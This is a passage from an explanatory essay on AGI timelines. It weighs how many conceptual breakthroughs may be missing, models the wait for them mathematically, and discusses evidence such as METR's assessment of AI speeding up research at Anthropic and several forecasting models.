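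More recent forecasters have mostly had to move their predicted dates for AGI earlier. Sarma and colleagues find this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and models based on computing power. For instance, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between one survey and the next.

These two records are compatible, because many of the older predictions have already failed, while nobody can yet check most of the newer ones. The move towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters underestimated what known methods could do, which is a reason to lower one's count. But it doesn't show that the last gap will close in the same way, and an expert who was right to expect faster progress could still be wrong about continual learning.

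### What people stand to gain

Most people who name a number have a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" after the launch of OpenAI's Astra, and noted in the same post that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, as The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports. Nvidia sells computing power, so it benefits if customers believe that is all they need. OpenAI once had a contractual interest in the term too, because a declaration of AGI would have affected its agreement with Microsoft. That is no longer the case, and Siegler thinks AGI has become just a marketing term.

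Hassabis has said that AGI shouldn't be a marketing term, but "one or two" breakthroughs is a convenient answer for Google. It implies that the winner will need both enormous computing power and original research, and he told Kantrowitz that Google was strong in both. His dates serve a purpose too, since according to Tom's Guide he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

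Sceptics have interests of their own. LeCun says he now devotes all his efforts to systems that learn abstract representations, which would matter less if language models were enough. IBM, where Rossi works, has a research project on combining neural networks with rules. Academics can rarely afford the largest training runs, so their work matters more if AGI still needs new ideas. Marcus has argued against relying on deep learning alone since at least 2018 and would have to concede a great deal if scaling succeeded. People who warn about AI's dangers, by contrast, may get more attention if AGI seems close.

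Having a stake in the answer doesn't mean that someone is insincere. People often join a company or start a research programme because of what they already believe about AI. But a statement is more informative when it appears to go against the speaker's interests, as when the head of a company that spends heavily on scaling says that scaling probably won't be enough. It would be equally informative if LeCun said that no new architecture was necessary, or if a chip maker said that one was.

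## From a count to a date

Two people who agree that AGI needs two more breakthroughs can still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. To turn a count into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how often breakthroughs happen, whether researchers have to find them in a particular order, and how long it takes to build a working system after the last one. Experts who give a count rarely provide any of these estimates.

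### The simplest model

If researchers find breakthroughs at random moments, at a constant average rate of r per year, the wait for each one averages 1/r years, with a standard deviation that is also 1/r. If AGI needs k breakthroughs, the average waits add up to k/r years. The variances also add, so the standard deviation of the total is √k/r years. At an average of one breakthrough every five years, the wait for one has a mean of five years and a standard deviation of five, while the wait for five has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of about 11.

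The chance of having all k within t years is the chance that at least k arrive in that time:

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If researchers make one breakthrough every five years on average, they should expect two in a decade, so rt = 2. The chance of finding none in that decade is e⁻², or about 14%, and the chance of finding exactly one is about 27%. So the chance of finding at least one is about 86%, at least two about 59%, and at least five about 5%.

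In this model, the expected wait for the next breakthrough stays the same, even after five years without one. Someone who thinks one breakthrough is missing should say "about five years" today and the same next year if it still hasn't come. Repeating the estimate follows from the model's assumptions, though it can look like bad forecasting.

One breakthrough every five years is a round figure. If the transformer and reasoning models are the only two breakthroughs since 2012, the rate is closer to one every seven or eight years. But two events are very weak evidence about a rate. A standard 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from one every 42 years to one every 2.4 years.

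Most people are unsure of the count too. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that no breakthroughs are missing, 25% each to one and two, 15% to three, 10% to five and 5% to ten. The table shows the chance of finding everything AGI needs within ten years, and its last column uses this forecaster's estimates.

| Average gap between breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed | Five needed | Unsure of the count |
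|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 39% | 9% | under 0.1% | 32% |
| 10 years | 63% | 26% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 5 years | 86% | 59% | 5% | 62% |
| 2 years | 99% | 96% | 56% | 88% |

Over these ranges, the rate matters about as much as the count, though people argue far more about the count. The forecaster's chance rises from 32% at the slowest rate to 88% at the fastest. Someone unsure of the rate instead, who gave all four rates equal weight, would put the chance at 72% if one breakthrough were missing and 15% if five were. The average wait depends only on k divided by r, so doubling the count lengthens it as much as halving the rate.

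If the count is zero, the rate of breakthroughs doesn't matter. The forecaster in the last column therefore gets at least a 20% chance of AGI within the decade, however slow breakthroughs are, provided that scaling alone can produce it in that time.

The count and the rate also have to refer to breakthroughs of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues found that one idea from 2012 to 2023 was worth a factor of ten or more, and six were worth a factor of at least 1.4. Suppose AGI needs about as much progress again. A forecaster could treat that as one large idea, at a rate of one every twelve years, or as six ideas, at a rate of one every two years. The average wait is twelve years either way, but the chance of finishing within three years is 22% for the single large idea and 0.4% for the six. The chance of waiting more than 24 years is 14% for the single idea and 2% for the six. If AGI depends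 on a few large ideas rather than many small ones, it is more likely to come very soon or very late, even when the average date is the same.

### What can change the rate

Assuming a constant rate of breakthroughs is convenient but hard to defend. AI Impacts found that conference attendance grew by 21% a year in the 2010s. If the rate of breakthroughs grew that fast, researchers could expect six in the next decade instead of two, and the chance of finding at least five would rise from 5% to 72%.

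Ideas could become hard enough to find to cancel out all of that gain, as seems to have happened with computer chips. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their analysis covers AI progress in general, though, and breakthroughs may not follow the same pattern.

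The simple model also assumes that researchers find one insight at a time. If separate groups instead look at once for five insights that don't depend on one another, and each takes five years to find on average, the last will arrive after an average of 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) years, or about 11.4 instead of 25. The chance of having all five within a decade rises to 48%.

This requires enough good researchers for every problem. If dividing one group among five problems makes each search five times slower, and people move to the remaining problems as each one is solved, the average goes back to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen worries that each idea may depend on the one before, in which case extra people wouldn't help with the later steps.

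Some insights may also be impossible to test until larger computers are available. If an idea shows its value only in training runs 100 times the size of today's, nobody will recognise it for a little over three years if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate of 4.1 times a year, or for nearly seven years if it only doubles each year. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow soon, because chip production, investment and energy supplies have limits.

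Finally, someone has to turn the idea into a working system. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype reasoning model in November 2023, ten months before it released o1, whereas backpropagation took decades. A three-year delay would reduce the chance of having a working system within ten years from 86% to 75% if one breakthrough is missing, and from 59% to 41% if two are.

### Whether AI can find the ideas

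This section has so far assumed that people make all the discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196*.

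The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had studied training data with Han, thinks AI research will go the same way. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's system had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

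AI has been much better at proving things than at deciding what is worth proving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. These companies would gain a great deal from a system that kept trying different combinations of known ideas.

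His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already seen what attention could do. Testing it also took little compute. One of today's largest training runs uses about 10²⁷ operations, enough to repeat every experiment in the transformer paper 25 million times. If the next breakthrough is a combination of that kind, companies have enough compute for an enormous search.

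### Proofs and learning methods

A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. An AI looking for a better learning method needs an equally dependable test. Pretraining has one, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The transformer would have passed this test even in small models, but an idea that helps only at large scale would fail if tested in small ones.

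Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that choosing a good measure is most of the work of building AGI, because an AI can learn to score well on a poor measure without getting any better at what matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that plenty of hard tests don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that general ideas tend to succeed on narrow tasks first. Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, and companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, but both turned out to be useful far more widely.

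This answer is convincing for learning from little data, since a few hours with a new game can reasonably test it. It is weaker for continual learning. The obvious way to test whether an AI can learn a job over a year is to give it the job for a year. Unless researchers find a faster test that predicts the result, an AI can't search through candidate methods nearly as fast as it searches for proofs. A whole new way of thinking about a subject may take even longer to check. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

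Data is another possible obstacle, because Patel's own study found that better data had contributed more than better model designs. He thinks AI can take over the work of improving data too. The main improvements came from filtering text and generating more of it, which machine-learning researchers did without expertise in its subjects.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how far AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic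 using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If AI raised the rate of breakthroughs by the same factor, the chance of finding two within ten years would rise from 59% to 85%, and the chance of finding five from 5% to 26%.

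But METR measured benchmark scores, which can rise through many small improvements. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Those contributions presumably include most of the large ideas, so the rate at which large ideas arrive may have risen much less than the overall pace.

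Other figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, and labour were all that research needed, progress would be 12 times as fast. Either they overestimated or something else is holding research back, such as computing power for experiments or good ideas about what to try. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

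Hanson returned to the argument in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, and gave several other possible explanations for the doubled pace. It might be a one-off jump, or it might come from tuning models to the benchmarks or from spending a larger share of training compute on reinforcement learning. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude that last explanation, since a company can shift compute to reinforcement learning without increasing its total any faster. Hanson also doubts that gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to most other jobs. This is his old view of content, and he still bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general tricks.

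Data from other companies is less striking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI. That length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than influential forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while most real work is messier. Searching for a missing idea is probably among the messiest kinds of work.

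### How many insights have to come first

Patel expects automated research to make about six years' worth of progress, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, in a single year. If breakthroughs otherwise came once every five years on average, a sixfold speedup would cut the average time for five of them from 25 years to about four, so the count would hardly affect the date.

That works only if AI can take over the research before anyone has found the missing ideas. If people first have to find one of the five at the old rate, the average wait is about eight years, and if they have to find three, it is about 17. So for anyone who expects AI to automate AI research, the total number of missing ideas matters less than the number needed before automation.

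Kokotajlo still thinks that no conceptual breakthroughs stand between today's AI and AGI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, he said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" soon afterwards. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, also argues that AI will start automating AI research within a year or two.

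Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI will shorten the delay between an idea and a working system, but people will still have to supply the ideas. Good ideas would then become more valuable, since the rest of research would be easy.

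Erdil's dates are later still, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself through many rounds of better software without needing much more computing power or real-world data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop is possible but thinks the evidence is too weak to show that it would last long enough to compress a decade of progress into months.

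Neither Patel nor Erdil starts from a count, but the simple model can explain the gap between their forecasts in two ways. At a rate of one breakthrough every five years, there is an even chance of AGI by spring 2040 if three are missing, and by mid-2030 if only one is. So Erdil could think three are missing and Patel only one. Or both could think three are missing, with Patel expecting them to arrive almost four times as fast. The second reading fits better because Patel's argument is nearly all about speed, so the two could be ten years apart on the date and still agree about what AI lacks.

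### A breakthrough that comes late

The last step to AGI could be more sudden and harder to see coming if one idea is missing than if none is. If nothing is missing, AI might still go from the level of a junior programmer to that of a senior researcher within months, but people would see the intermediate stages. Each stage would probably need a huge training run, which governments could monitor.

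If one idea is missing, the step to AGI could depend on a single researcher's insight, which is much harder for a government to notice than a new data centre. For example, if current models lack only the ability to develop new concepts from experience, the first system with that ability would have all their other advantages from the start. AI might then go from being unable to do a scientist's whole job to doing it better than any scientist, with little in between.

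A longer wait would make the jump larger. Kokotajlo made a related point at the end of 2025, suggesting that if AGI comes late, change should be extremely fast afterwards, because so much computing power will have accumulated and the first methods to work will probably be inefficient and easy to improve. In the AI Futures Project's own model, however, early arrival tends to go with fast change, because the same assumptions about automation speed up both stages.

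The history of reasoning models is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump. They were the largest widely known advance of recent years, and they improved with each release. Companies also test a new method on small models first, so they would probably see partial success before they had anything superhuman.

It is also unclear whether developers could add the missing idea to existing models. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things, so a system that learned continually might have to give up some of the breadth that makes the argument alarming. Even if only one breakthrough is needed, researchers could find it in 2028 and still need several years of scaling to reach AGI, in which case the change would be gradual.

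### Forecasts that avoid the count

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors do without a list of ideas altogether. They treat AI research as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. In the simplest version each year is one trial, and the forecaster chooses p, the chance of success that would have seemed reasonable for the first one. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

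m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

If the trials began in 1956, there had been 70 failures by 2026. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets p = 1/2, which gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2050. Davidson rejected that starting point because nobody should have expected an even chance of success in the first year. With p = 1/300, the chance by 2050 is 6%. Epoch AI summarised Davidson's overall results as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

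Missing ideas affect this forecast only through the failures. Each year without AGI is evidence that the problem is hard, whether it needs many insights or one very difficult one. The method can't use any other evidence about what is missing, so a year in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis counts as a failure just as a year without progress does.

Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial, such as a year of one researcher's work, which gives recent years much more weight. If research effort doubles every four years, the next four years will contain as many trials as all of history so far, and the formula can give a chance of success as high as 50% for that period. The definition of a trial affects this forecast much as the definition of an insight affects the Median Group's.

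The AI Futures Model, built by Kokotajlo's group, is far more detailed. It starts from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, then extends the trend to the point where AI could replace all of a company's programmers. The next stage depends on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. When AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, AI can take over AI research entirely. The final stage estimates how quickly AI improves itself after that.

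The model does not separately represent continual learning or any other particular gap. Past insights helped produce the trend, so extending it assumes that new ones will keep coming. The model includes a parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find, and this growing difficulty can outweigh improvements in taste. In the December 2025 version, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's boost to research would typically take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

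A missing idea that scaling can't replace would be a more serious problem, because no length of programming task would then be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough, and adds forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The required length had also been a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He has considered giving new approaches a fixed chance each year of changing the slope of the trend, which would add an arrival rate to the model.

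In December 2025, improvements to the group's model pushed its date for fully automated programming three to five years later. METR's report then moved the group's forecasts earlier. Less than three months before the report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. All the group's forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI overtaking those researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

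Several simpler extrapolations in the same update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but most of them rely on the same few months of data from one company. They also assume that research taste, the ability to choose which unproven ideas to pursue, will keep improving as other abilities have. That is uncertain, because choosing ideas is the part of research with the least feedback to learn from.
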